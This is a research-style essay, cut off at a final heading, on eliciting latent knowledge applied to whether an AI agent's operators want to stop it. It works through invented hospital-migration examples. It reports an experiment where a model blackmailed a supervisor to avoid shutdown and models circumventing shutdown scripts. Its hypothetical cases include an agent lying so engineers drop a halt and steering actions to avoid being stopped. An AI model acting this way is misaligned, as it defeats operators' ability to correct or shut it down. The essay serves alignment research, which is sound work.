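# The human-simulator problem in eliciting what an AI agent believes about its operators' wish to stop it

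## What is the problem, and which ideas does it rest on?

The human-simulator problem is a difficulty in training an AI system to report what it believes. People can reward only the answers they judge to be right, so the system may learn to give the answer a person would reach, whether or not the system believes it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the problem for facts about the physical world, using the example of a diamond in a vault. The problem also arises for facts about people's minds, such as whether the people in charge of an AI agent want to stop it.

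Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database overnight. Its operators, meaning the people entitled to stop it, are two engineers who approved the job and have not withdrawn their approval. One of them asks for a copy of the old database, the other postpones the next job in the queue, and their messages get shorter. From these details, and from months of working with the pair, the agent predicts that they already want the work halted and will say so within the hour. An outsider who read the same messages would think the engineers were content. The designer of the agent's shutdown mechanism would like to have the agent's prediction now, while half the records are still in the old database. The designer can ask the agent whether its operators want it to stop, but it is hard to train the agent to answer from its own prediction, because the outsider's conclusion would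 have scored equally well on every question in the training set.

### Stopping an agent, and the wish behind the button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed what is now called the shutdown problem. They wanted a capable agent that stops when its programmers press a shutdown button, does nothing to prevent them from pressing it or make them press it, and otherwise does its work. They also wanted any agents it builds to obey the same button. This is easy for a simple program but becomes hard once an agent can think of disabling the button or talking its programmers out of using it, because for almost any goal the agent will achieve more by continuing to run.

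Rewarding the agent for shutting down can still leave it with an incentive to influence whether it is shut down. If it expects 10 units of value from its ordinary work and 4 from an obedient shutdown, it will sacrifice a little of the work to make a press of the shutdown button less likely. If the reward is raised to 15, the agent gains by getting the programmers to press the button, if need be by doing something harmful enough to alarm them. Formal shutdown designs start from attempts to balance these two incentives.

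An agent that knows what its programmers want may still have no reason to care. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that discovers its programmers meant to give it a different goal. By default it has a reason to conceal the mismatch, because correction would count as a loss under its actual goal. Operators therefore need two separate things: an agent that acts on their wish, and a way to find out what it believes that wish is. The human-simulator problem concerns the second.

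The operators' wish matters even when there is a shutdown button, because the button is only a means of carrying out that wish. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when we want it to shut down, a definition that doesn't mention a button. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is shutdownable in this sense without any special design. It has no idea that anyone could switch it off and no means of interfering, so it shuts down when people want it to. For more powerful agents, Thornley introduces a button, which would make them shutdownable if it always worked, if people could press it whenever they wanted it pressed, and if the agent always obeyed it.

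Whether the button is pressed can still differ from what the operators want. In the hospital case, the button may work perfectly and the agent may be ready to obey, but the engineers who want the job stopped have not yet given the order, perhaps because each assumes the other will. Somebody could also lean on the button by accident when nobody wants the agent to stop. Soares and colleagues said they did not expect anyone to fit their buttons to real agents. They chose the button because it gave them a small formal model of a larger question about correction.

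*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the button with a shutdown request, which people might make in any form. It also drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. A request is closer than a button press to the wish itself, but it is still an action, and people may take it only some time after they begin to want the agent stopped.

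There is already some evidence that models act on beliefs about what people intend before they receive any command. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, although nobody had pressed a button or asked it to stop. The inference was easy, and a person with the same emails could presumably have made it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent can infer more than the people around it.

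Another set of results in Thorstad's review shows how much a model's response to shutdown can depend on whether its operators' wish is clear. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Researchers at DeepMind later tried clearer wording on three leading models. The resistance vanished when they explained how the model should shut itself down, and also when they gave a reason for the shutdown. Self-preservation is a poor explanation of that pattern, particularly as the reason given was that a more capable system would replace the model. It looks more as if the models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow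 the shutdown, and had to guess which one their operators cared about more.

### The SmartVault

If designers want an agent to respond to the wish itself, they need access to what the agent believes about it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the general problem of getting a trained system to report things that it knows and its questioners cannot observe. Whether something is latent depends on who is asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. Better instruments are not always enough. In another of their examples, a drone streams all its camera and laser-ranging data to a person who cannot read the laser data, while the drone's software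 uses it to work out the shapes of nearby objects.

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with a story about the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too numerous and intricate for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor. People judge the predicted footage (in practice a second model learns to imitate their judgments), and the system carries out the sequence whose footage looks best.

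The judges see only footage, and a possible sequence of actions may let the diamond be taken while leaving a convincing fake or putting a false picture in front of the lens. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for lay readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera, and points out that the thief has not outwitted the system. Training rewarded the system for footage that pleases the judges, and the photograph produces such footage.

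Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but decline to rely on it, partly because a sufficiently clever plan might defeat all the cameras at once, and partly because the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system. They would rather ask the predictor what is going on.

The predictor should have knowledge to elicit. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left with it, its calculations must account for the tampering, or the forecast would have been different. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of "knowledge". Their informal criteria include some feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact in question and thereby improves the model's predictions.

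To get at this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault using plans so simple that people can tell exactly what happened from the footage and the list of actions. It may occasionally tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. People write down the answers they are sure of, and the reporter learns to match them. They hope it will then answer just as truthfully about plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight because the predictor has already inferred what is happening in the room, and translating that into words seems the most natural way to answer.

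### Two ways to answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets to show how the hope could fail. A Bayes net represents a probability model as a diagram. Each node stands for something that could turn out one way or another, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, these numbers determine the probability of every possible combination of node values. Inference is working out the probabilities of the remaining nodes once some are known.

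A toy version of the person's net needs only three nodes (the numbers that follow are invented for illustration). *D* stands for the diamond being in the room, *T* for someone having tampered with the camera, and *V* for the footage showing a diamond. Arrows run from *D* and *T* to *V*. An honest camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one, and a camera that someone has tampered with always shows one. After reading through the actions the person thinks it an even bet that the diamond is still there, sees nothing that resembles tampering, and gives that a probability of one in a hundred, whether or not the diamond has gone. Then the footage arrives, and it shows a diamond. It would certainly do so if the diamond were there, and would do so one time in a hundred if it were not:

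P(*D* given *V*) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

The person answers yes, and on the evidence available this is a reasonable answer.

The predictor's net may look nothing like this. Christiano and colleagues imagine one with a node for every point in space, recording what is there, but no node for the diamond's location. Suppose the predictor has followed a long sequence of actions, one of which feeds a stored image to the camera through a fault that no person knows about. It assigns a probability close to one to the camera showing a diamond, but close to zero to a diamond being on the pedestal.

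A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's own belief into human terms. It uses the probabilities the predictor has computed for all those points in space to find where the diamond probably is. It then checks which of the person's categories that location falls under (inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country). This sets the value of the person's node *D*, and the reporter answers no.

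A *human simulator* is a reporter that gives the answer a person would reach from the available observations. It takes from the predictor only what a person could have seen, which is the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage. It enters these into the person's net and repeats the person's calculation above. The result is 99%, so the reporter answers yes.

On the questions used for training, nobody could tell the two apart:

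| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes, so it can serve in training | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond off in full view | Yes, so it can serve in training | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond on camera, then tapes a photograph over the lens | Yes, so it can serve in training | No | No |
| The vault feeds a stored image to the camera, and the diamond then disappears | No | No | Yes |

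Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the ones people wrote down. Both reporters have zero loss on the first three rows, and the fourth row cannot go into the training set because no one knows its correct label. The data therefore give no reason to prefer either reporter. If an evaluator makes a mistake, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake, over the direct translator, whose correct answer increases its loss. Christiano and colleagues remark that the human simulator "is in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since a human did produce them. They still focus mostly on the case of perfect labels, because even then nothing guarantees that training will produce the direct translator.

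The human simulator correctly works out what a person would conclude, and its answer is wrong only because the questioner wanted to know something else. It needs no motive to mislead, so it would be a mistake to think of it as a liar. Training would not have to build this ability from nothing. Christiano and colleagues point out that a realistic predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. They treat this as a side issue in the vault example, since the reporter might equally learn to model people on its own. But an agent that forecasts what its operators will do next has to model people to make the forecast.

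The example is unrealistic, as Christiano and colleagues agree, because no neural network reasons by tidy inference over labelled nodes. But they want a training method that works whatever the predictor's internal structure, so a single possible predictor on which a method fails is enough to reject it. They also expect a messier predictor to make honest reporting harder, if anything. The example cannot be used to estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator.

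*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models for stricter oversight than they meet in training, still explains ELK using the same two reporters. Friedl and colleagues have since formalised the worry by proving that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

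### Finding one model's concepts in another

Direct translation was easy in the example above because it was obvious which points in space counted as "inside the vault". In general, someone has to say which parts of the predictor's model correspond to which human concepts. When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

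Wentworth (2020) had already described much the same difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, starting from human values. People care about things like trees, cars and the happiness of others. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. Yet people want the real thing, not just their own estimate of it. Someone who hopes that a friend is happy is not satisfied by a smile that turns out to be a grimace. The pointers problem is to define what it means for something in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to such a variable, and to find what, if anything, does.

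One of Wentworth's examples closely resembles the human simulator. An AI tries to learn what a person values by showing them pictures from various possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a distant country. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures happen to include news coverage of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Like the reporter trained on easy questions, it has learned what people conclude from the evidence they see, when they wanted it to learn about the facts behind that evidence.

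A concept may also correspond to nothing in the world. A person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and better translation between models won't help, because there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model of the world inherits the person's mistakes, but the AI's own model may not include the things the person cares about. Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless, since a concept like "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs across the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise it. He works with an idealised reasoner, whose model is if anything more orderly than a real person's. Christiano and colleagues consider the pointers problem essentially equivalent to their own problem of matching a predictor's model to a human one, which they call ontology identification.

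An AI that predicts what operators will do would probably benefit from representing their wish to stop the agent, because that wish affects their behavior, such as asking for backups, putting off the next job, or looking up the procedure for a halt. But it might not need to. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology, with no reference to any individual's preferences or beliefs. If two engineers oversee an agent's database job, a predictor of that kind might foresee the order to halt the job without representing either engineer's wish to halt it. There may also be no single wish to represent if the engineers disagree. Thornley defines a shutdownable agent by assuming that people all want the same thing, but admits that this is false.

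The diamond's location does not depend on what anyone thinks, so a reporter that only works out what people think can be wrong about it. But the operators' wish to stop the agent exists only in their minds, so a reporter that simulates them may be describing the fact it was supposed to report.

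## What exactly are the two reporters when the question is what the operators want?

Christiano and colleagues defined the direct translator and the human simulator for a question about a diamond, where the diamond, the footage of it and the person watching the footage are separate things. When the question is whether the operators want the agent to stop, a human simulator could copy the answer of an onlooker who watches the operators, or the answer of one of the operators. These are two different human simulators, and distinguishing them requires some notation.

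### The variables

We'll consider the hospital job at a fixed moment, say two in the morning, and assume for simplicity that the two engineers want the same thing.

- *W* is the operators' wish. It is 1 if they want the agent to stop at that moment and 0 if they do not.
- *S* is what the operators have seen, such as the progress log and each other's messages.
- *B* is what they say and do: the request for a copy of the old database, the postponed job, the short messages.
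- *R* is the reply they would give if someone asked them at that moment whether they want the agent to stop.
- *X* is what an onlooker sees, which here is the message thread without the months of acquaintance that the agent has.
- *z* is the internal state of the predictor, the part of the agent that forecasts what will happen next.

*W* represents whether the operators want the agent to stop now, given what they know. If the agent is corrupting records and they have not noticed, *W* may well be 0, even though they would want it to stop at once if they knew. A separate variable represents what they would want if they knew. In a design where the agent shuts down whenever *W* is 1, *W* is the *shutdown trigger*, the variable in the agent's world model whose value makes it shut down. A trigger of this kind can be called an *operator-intent variable*.

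The engineers want a halt because of what they have seen, and this wish affects their behavior, some of which an onlooker sees. The agent can therefore infer *W* from both its causes and its effects. It may know that an engineer has just opened an alarming log, and it may notice that the messages have become shorter, while the onlooker has only the messages.

*R* depends on *W*, on who is asking, and on what the engineers expect to happen if they say yes. *R* is usually hypothetical, because nobody asks. Asking might also change the wish. An engineer who has been vaguely uneasy may decide in favor of a halt only when someone mentions the possibility, so a yes would accurately report a wish that didn't exist before the question.

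In a concrete version given by Christiano and colleagues, *z* is a list of numbers describing one way things might be. One part of their predictor proposes values of *z* from the early observations and the planned actions. Another proposes values after seeing how things turned out, and a third turns *z* into predicted observations. Training penalizes poor predictions and any gap between the proposals made before and after the outcome. The reporter receives only the question and *z*. Each draw of *z* describes a single possibility, so it takes many draws to get a probability. Some draws might describe a night when the engineers want a halt, and others a night when they are content.

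### Three ways to answer from the same internal state

Christiano and colleagues describe the two reporters most exactly using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in this example see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. The predictor keeps a list of possible cell histories, each with a probability. When asked whether an object is at a certain place, the translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain the matching pattern of cells there. The simulator works out what people would have seen and concluded in each history, then averages those conclusions.

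This recipe carries over to a wish. Let *h* be one possible history of the night, including what goes on in the engineers' minds, and let p(*h*) be the probability that the predictor gives it in its present state. (Here *z* stands for the whole state, with all its possibilities, and not for a single draw.) Write *w*(*h*) = 1 if the operators want the agent stopped in that history, and 0 otherwise. The direct translator reports

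P(*W* = 1 given *z*) = sum over *h* of p(*h*) × *w*(*h*)

An *observer simulator* is a human simulator that gives an onlooker's conclusion about the operators' wish. Let *x*(*h*) be what the onlooker would see in history *h*, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the onlooker would then give to the operators wanting a halt. The observer simulator reports

sum over *h* of p(*h*) × *q*(*x*(*h*))

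An *answer simulator* is a human simulator that gives the reply the operators would make if someone asked about their wish. With *r*(*h*) = 1 if they would say yes in history *h*, and 0 otherwise, it reports

sum over *h* of p(*h*) × *r*(*h*)

Suppose the predictor considers three histories, in all of which the onlooker would see the same messages (the numbers are invented):

| Possible history | Probability | Do they want a halt? | Would they say yes? | Onlooker's probability |
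|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers want a halt and would say so | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| They want a halt, but each would leave the decision to the other and say no | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| They are content and would say so | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The direct translator reports 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, the answer simulator 0.6, and the observer simulator 0.1. If the reporter has to answer yes or no, some of these differences are lost. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable, so the honest answer here is yes. The answer simulator would also say yes, so nobody could tell it from the translator.

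The onlooker's probability *q* has a standard form. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an idealized person who starts with every state of the world they can conceive of, keeps those that fit what they have observed, and puts the result into words, such as "a cat was in the room until recently but has probably left." An idealized onlooker would do the same with the engineers' possible states of mind. Real onlookers make mistakes, and *q* can reflect those too.

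The engineers' reply *r* does not fit this form, because people ordinarily have some access to what they want before they decide what to say about it, and don't work it out by reading their own messages. The causal diagrams of Friedl and colleagues can represent this difference. In one, an arrow runs from the truth to the person who evaluates the answers, and in another the evaluator has to infer the truth from other things. An operator who labels data about *W* is at least roughly in the first position, and an onlooker is in the second.

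The formulas also show what information each reporter uses. The direct translator needs the information in *z* that determines *W*, and a rule for which states of mind count as wanting a halt. It can ignore the onlooker and the reply. The observer simulator needs *X* and a model of how onlookers judge people, and can ignore *W*. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the same property in its vault example, where the human simulator always gives the same answer for identical footage. The answer simulator needs *R*. It may get *R* by first working out *W* and then predicting what these engineers would admit to, in which case it contains a direct translator as one of its steps. Or it may rely on a shortcut, such as assuming that the engineers always say everything is fine.

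### Who writes the labels

Training data about a wish could come from people in either position. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes the chain of events that produces a label. A strawberry comes from a farm, one person puts it on a pedestal, and a second person sees it, classifies it and presses a button. The designers mean the label to refer to the strawberry, but the training signal is the button press. Christiano and colleagues quote Yudkowsky as saying that the best possible classifier of those presses will always include the second person's part in the chain.

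If an onlooker labels the hospital data, the chain of causes is similar. The engineers see something alarming and want a halt, their messages get shorter, and the onlooker reads the messages and ticks a box. The best way to predict the tick is to model the onlooker's mind, which doesn't contain the engineers' wish. If the engineers tick the box themselves, the best prediction comes from modelling their minds, which do contain the wish the designer wants to know about. The reporter still goes wrong if it predicts the tick instead of reporting the wish.

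Christiano and colleagues considered a related change of labeler for the vault, in which a trusted person runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The person running the vault thinks of three and exploits one of them. The observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies this observer now gets the label wrong. But an observer who checked all hundred flaws would find the exploited one, so a reporter that reasons like a very thorough observer would again match every label.

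Having the operators do the labeling instead of an onlooker is a deeper change. An onlooker who considered every state of mind the engineers could be in would still have only the messages to tell which one was real. The operators' labels can therefore expose an observer simulator on nights when even a thorough onlooker would be wrong. They help much less against an answer simulator, because the labels are the operators' answers.

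### A way of computing an answer

The term "human simulator" refers to a reporter's structure, the route it takes from the input to the answer. A reporter can have this structure without any wish to look good, though it is easy to imagine either simulator as an AI that wants to please. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* slightly encourages that reading when it describes outputs "optimized for what the evaluator can currently observe".

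A system with no predictor could be trained to read message threads and say whether the writers wanted a halt, using examples that people have labeled without error. "Work out the answer" describes what it learns at least as well as "guess what people would say", and is simpler because it skips the step of thinking about the labelers. The system will probably still fail on a thread whose signs are too faint for any person to read, because it was trained only on signs that people can read. Making it more honest would not help, because it has not worked out the answer.

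The predictor learns by forecasting what the engineers do next. This requires no human labels, so the predictor can become better than any person at inferring what they want. The reporter benefits only if it uses what the predictor has inferred about whether they want to stop the agent, as a direct translator does. A reporter that takes the messages from the predictor and judges them afresh doesn't use those inferences, even if it accurately reports its own judgment. Such a reporter need not reason the way people do, as long as its judgments match theirs on the training questions.

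A simulator can also reuse the predictor's model of people instead of doing its own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together. They warn against sharing parameters between the two to help the reporter learn faster from less data, because doing so might favor imitating people over reporting honestly.

### Neighboring parts of one model

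A reporter's reuse of the predictor's computation matters more when the question is about a wish. In the vault example, the diamond's location and an onlooker's belief about it are different kinds of fact, and a predictor might model doors and robbers in detail but onlookers only crudely. The hospital agent needs a finer model of people. To predict the next message, it probably has to represent something like what the engineers have seen, what they want as a result, and what they will say. The direct translator reads off what they want, and the answer simulator reads off what they will say. The answer simulator may need hardly any computation of its own, because it can insert the question "Do you want me to stop?" into the thread and have the predictor forecast the reply.

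In the Game of Life example, Christiano and colleagues compare the two reporters by the one complicated component each needs. The translator needs a dictionary from patterns of cells to objects, and the simulator needs a model of how people infer objects from counts. If the patterns are very large, the dictionary may be more complicated than the model. A predictor that mainly predicts people already contains much of what the simulator needs. It may also contain much of the dictionary, if it represents wishes much as humans do. It is hard to say in general which reporter benefits more.

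Looking inside the model may not settle the matter easily. Christiano and colleagues note that a neuron that seems to track whether the diamond is in the room might instead track whether a human thinks it is. They suggest checking how the neuron relates to others. In the hospital agent, there could be one neuron for whether the engineers want a halt, one for whether they are about to say so, and one for whether they appear to others to want it. On most nights all three would be active together and connected to the same messages, so this check would be less useful for telling them apart.

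One recent system writes out both something like a user's wish and the user's reply in plain text. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play a person using a chatbot. Before each of the user's replies, the model writes a hidden evaluation of the chatbot's last answer, including a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5. The hidden evaluation is useful because people often keep their judgments to themselves, and a user who sees that an answer is incomplete may simply rephrase the request. In the paper's example conversation, the simulated user privately rates an answer 5 out of 5 and then just asks for a sample file. A direct translator for this model would copy the rating, which appears a line or two above the reply.

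However, the real users whose conversations went into the training data had left no record of their private thoughts, so Naous and colleagues had Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and write 238,636 evaluations on the users' behalf. One of the private thoughts in the printed example begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error", which is how an onlooker would put it. The "internal thought" entry, which resembles *W*, is thus closer to *q*(*X*), an onlooker's guess presented as the user's own thought. A reporter could copy that entry faithfully and still be an observer simulator. Naous and colleagues caution that outside judges may agree poorly with users' own assessments, although they report that their training brought the models' ratings closer to human judgments.

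### Ten thousand labeled episodes

The data can give the answer simulator an outright advantage. Suppose the hospital's engineers review 10,000 past episodes (all figures are invented) and tick yes or no for whether they wanted the agent to stop at the marked moment. In 20 cases they had wanted it to stop but kept quiet, and they tick no because their manager will read the form. Suppose also that the predictor can tell both what they wanted and what they will tick.

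A perfect direct translator is right about the wish in all 10,000 cases, but training marks it wrong in the 20 cases where the label is bad. A perfect answer simulator matches every label, so it is wrong about the wish in those 20 cases and is never marked wrong. Training reduces marked errors, so it favors the answer simulator. Removing the 20 bad labels gives both reporters a score of 9,980 out of 9,980, and the data then give no reason to choose either. Further cleaning can't put the translator ahead, because the labels are ticks and the answer simulator predicts every tick correctly. A real answer simulator would make some mistakes, however, and if it mispredicted more than 20 of the original ticks, the translator would score higher.

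The example depends on the 20 misreports being predictable. Friedl and colleagues distinguish systematic mistakes, which an agent can learn to anticipate, from noisy ones, which it cannot. If the engineers had ticked the wrong box by accident 20 times, the best guess at each tick would still be the true wish, so both reporters would have 20 marked errors. With 15 evasions and 5 accidents, the translator would have 20 marked errors and the answer simulator 5. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* and *A problem and three ideas* make the same point about questions in general. The first adds that free-text answers give a further advantage to a policy of saying what people would say, because many wordings are correct and the system has to pick the one a person would use. An engineer might write "I was getting nervous" where the translator says "yes", a mismatch that the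 tick boxes in the example prevent.

Labels from an onlooker would change the scores. Suppose the onlooker misreads the engineers' wish in 300 episodes, none of them among the 20 that the engineers misreport:

| Reporter | Marked wrong if the operators label | Marked wrong if the onlooker labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 20 | 300 |
| Answer simulator | 0 | 320 |
| Observer simulator | 320 | 0 |

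In each column, the reporter that copies whoever wrote the labels scores highest. The operators' labels are still the better ones, because with them the translator scores only slightly below the top reporter, while the observer simulator scores far below it.

Christiano and colleagues consider a more favorable case than the engineers', in which training already leans toward the honest reporter when the labels are perfect. They say that if 10,000 examples were enough to train that reporter, it could clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The engineers' error rate, 20 in 10,000, is twenty times that threshold.

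Finding the 20 bad labels would be difficult. Someone who doubts a label about the diamond can open the vault. To check a label about a wish, the hospital would have to rely on the engineers' behavior at the time or question them again. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that asking people directly what they prefer may be less accurate than drawing out their reasons. Asking the engineers what had worried them that night might therefore correct some of the labels. But if they ticked no because their manager would read the form, they may give the same answer again.

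## When do their answers differ, and when does the difference disappear?

In the example with three possible histories, each of the three reporters gave a different probability that the engineers wanted a halt. On other nights all three would give the same probability, and on some of those nights the hospital's records would still be in danger. Whether the reporters differ depends partly on what has gone wrong and partly on which of two wishes the designer asks about.

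### Current and informed wishes

*W* is the operators' *current wish*, what they want now given what they know. Their *informed wish* is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts the agent knows. An engineer who hasn't noticed that the new database is losing allergy records may have an informed wish to stop the job but no current one.

The informed wish is hypothetical, but it is based on something the engineer already cares about. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth observes that people care about things they will never find out, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily. Likewise, the engineer wants the records to be correct whether or not she ever checks them.

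Unlike the current wish, an informed wish doesn't affect what the engineers write and do while they remain uninformed, because people act on what they believe about the situation. An agent trained to predict their behavior may therefore never have worked out their informed wish. To report it, the agent may have to combine what it knows about the database with what it knows about the engineers.

The definition also doesn't specify how the operators would learn the facts. Wentworth suggests that genetic engineering might not fit a premodern thinker's model of the world at all. Operators might need so much teaching to understand some facts that the teaching would change what they want. In the cases below, an engineer could understand the missing facts from a sentence or two.

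### Five nights at the hospital

Each case is a version of the hospital job at two in the morning. We assume that at every moment there is a definite answer to whether the engineers want the agent to stop, and that the agent understands the situation correctly.

1. Hidden fault. The new database is cutting off long allergy entries. Only the agent has noticed, and the engineers are happy for the job to continue.
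2. Blocked order. The engineers have noticed the missing allergies and sent an order to stop, but a mail filter is holding it back. The onlooker sees a thread that ends with a cheerful message from midnight. The agent infers what the engineers want from their failed attempts to log in to the control panel.
3. Changed minds. At one o'clock the engineers noticed the missing allergies and wanted a halt. The agent told them that the entries were old test data, which it knew to be false, and they now want it to continue.
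4. Polite reply. The engineers see a count of failed records on their dashboard and want a halt. Each thinks the other is keen to finish, so both write "carry on". The agent knows that the count is a display error and that no records have failed.
5. Undecided step. The agent will next move either archived records or those of the intensive-care unit. The engineers have not thought about stopping it, but they will want it to stop if it starts on intensive care.

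The table gives each reporter's probability that the engineers want a halt, then its probability that they would want one if informed. The numbers are invented. For the informed wish, the answer simulator predicts the engineers' reply to "Would you want me to stop if you knew what I know?" The figures are for engineers who take this as a routine question, not a warning.

| Night | Current wish: direct translator | Current wish: observer simulator | Current wish: answer simulator | Informed wish: direct translator | Informed wish: observer simulator | Informed wish: answer simulator |
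|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden fault | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2. Blocked order | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3. Changed minds | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4. Polite reply | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5. Undecided step | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.90 or 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

### A fault that nobody has noticed

On the night of the hidden fault, every reporter correctly puts the engineers' current wish to stop the agent at 0.02. The engineers don't want it to stop, an onlooker can see that they don't, and they would say so if asked. In the vault example, the human simulator was wrong because the person didn't know about the theft. Here the engineers don't want a halt because they don't know about the fault, so a reporter that only works out what people think still gets the right answer.

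The reporters now give the same answer, but that answer does not protect the patients. An agent that stops only when its operators currently want it to will keep cutting off allergy entries, even if its reporter is honest.

Christiano and colleagues say the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator fills in what the human *would* believe after seeing the footage. These are the same when the question is about the engineers' current wish, but they differ again when it is about the informed wish.

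Suppose that anyone who knows the engineers would give a 0.98 chance that they'd want a halt if they learned of a serious fault, and a 0.02 chance if they learned that there was none. The agent is 97% sure that there is a fault, and the onlooker gives it 3%. The direct translator and the observer simulator then report

translator: 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 ≈ 0.95

observer simulator: 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

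Both calculations use the same figures for the engineers. They differ only because of the fault, which is a fact about a database and is as hard for people to see as the missing diamond. A designer could ask about the fault directly and would then face the original ELK problem, but someone would first have to think of asking about allergy entries. The question about the informed wish covers any fault that the engineers would mind.

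### An order that never arrives

The blocked order produces the ordinary ELK gap, because the mail filter hides the order from the onlooker as a photograph taped over the lens hides the scene. The engineers want a halt and the agent has worked this out, but the onlooker has only a cheerful message from two hours ago. The translator's probability that the engineers want a halt is 0.95, and the observer simulator's is 0.05.

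The answer simulator is right on this night, because the engineers would say yes if someone asked them, but only if the designer trained it to predict what they would say. If the training data were the replies that reached the agent, the simulator might have learned to predict what comes through the filter. It would then treat the engineers' silence as contentment.

### Wishes that the agent helps to shape

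The row for the changed minds is identical to the row for the hidden fault, although an hour earlier the engineers wanted a halt. The translator's 0.02 is honest and correct, and it is true only because the agent deceived them. An honest reporter is no safeguard against a dishonest summary, because the reporter answers a question about the engineers' wish and the summary has already changed it. (Whether ARC's definition of ELK was meant to cover such influence is a separate question.)

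Suppose instead that the entries had been old test data and the agent had truthfully said so. The current wish would again be 0.02, but now the translator would also give a low number for the informed wish. The informed wish can therefore distinguish operators who learned something from operators who believed something false. It doesn't correct for every kind of pressure. If the agent had flattered the engineers, or exploited their pride in never missing a deadline, they might know every relevant fact about the records and still want to continue.

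The undecided step raises a problem of timing. At two o'clock the engineers don't want a halt, and the translator correctly says 0.03. If the designer asks what they will want in ten minutes, the answer depends on the agent: 0.90 if it starts on the intensive-care records and 0.05 if it starts on the archive. The informed wish is split in the same way, because the agent's next step is one of the facts the engineers would want to know. If the agent is equally likely to do either, its overall probability is

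0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the agent not having chosen an action yet, although it looks like uncertainty about the engineers. The operators would learn much more from two conditional answers, one for each action. The agent would also learn which action would avoid making the engineers want to stop it, and could use that if it prefers to keep running.

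The answer simulator gives 0.40 because asking the engineers might make them want a halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised 2026) discusses a similar problem for one theory of self-knowledge. According to this theory, people find out whether they believe there will be a third world war by thinking about world politics, not by looking inward. Critics object that this thinking may produce a new belief instead of revealing an existing one.

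### How well do people know what they want?

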